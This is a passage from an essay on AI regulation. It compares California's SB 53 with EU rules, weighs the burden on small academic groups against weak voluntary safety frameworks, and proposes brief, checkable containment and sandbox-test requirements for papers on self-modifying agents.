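| California's SB 53 | None | None | Risk framework, regular summaries and incident reports |

SB 53 does not apply to the Whittle group because the group has not trained a large model. The size of its university would not exempt it, since a large university can easily have revenue above $500 million. The small company has the heaviest duties relative to its resources, because the EU's rules depend on a system's purpose, not the size of the team that built it. That seems fair to job applicants, who can miss out on work because of a faulty tool, whoever made it.

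### Burdens on small groups and weak enforcement

Wernick and Meding object that the EU's rules could hold academics to the same standards as Google or Meta, although academics lack the time, money and legal expertise. A draft code of practice for general-purpose models added roughly 50 pages of requirements. Their strongest point is that a group that can't tell whether an upload ends its exemption has to pay for advice, risk breaking the rules or publish less.

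Formal duties can also produce paperwork that protects nobody. Several of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as asking a language model to write the ethics section.

The opposite complaint is that voluntary rules fail in the most important cases. The California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The surveys of agents and large models found similar gaps. A laboratory can also rewrite a voluntary policy that becomes inconvenient.

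These complaints are mostly about different developers, so size thresholds resolve much of the conflict. California's legislature chose them partly to avoid burdening smaller companies. But the threshold for computing power counts only training, which is a poor guide to the danger of an evolved harness or the Toronto team's worm, so lowering it wouldn't help.

For small groups, a short requirement that can be checked is probably better than a long one that nobody reads. USENIX's rule on artefacts works this way, since a committee can test a link in minutes and authors who must withhold something can explain why. For papers on self-modifying agents, conferences could add a question about containment and ask for the output of the sandbox test. The Whittle group could answer in an afternoon, and a reviewer could repeat the test.
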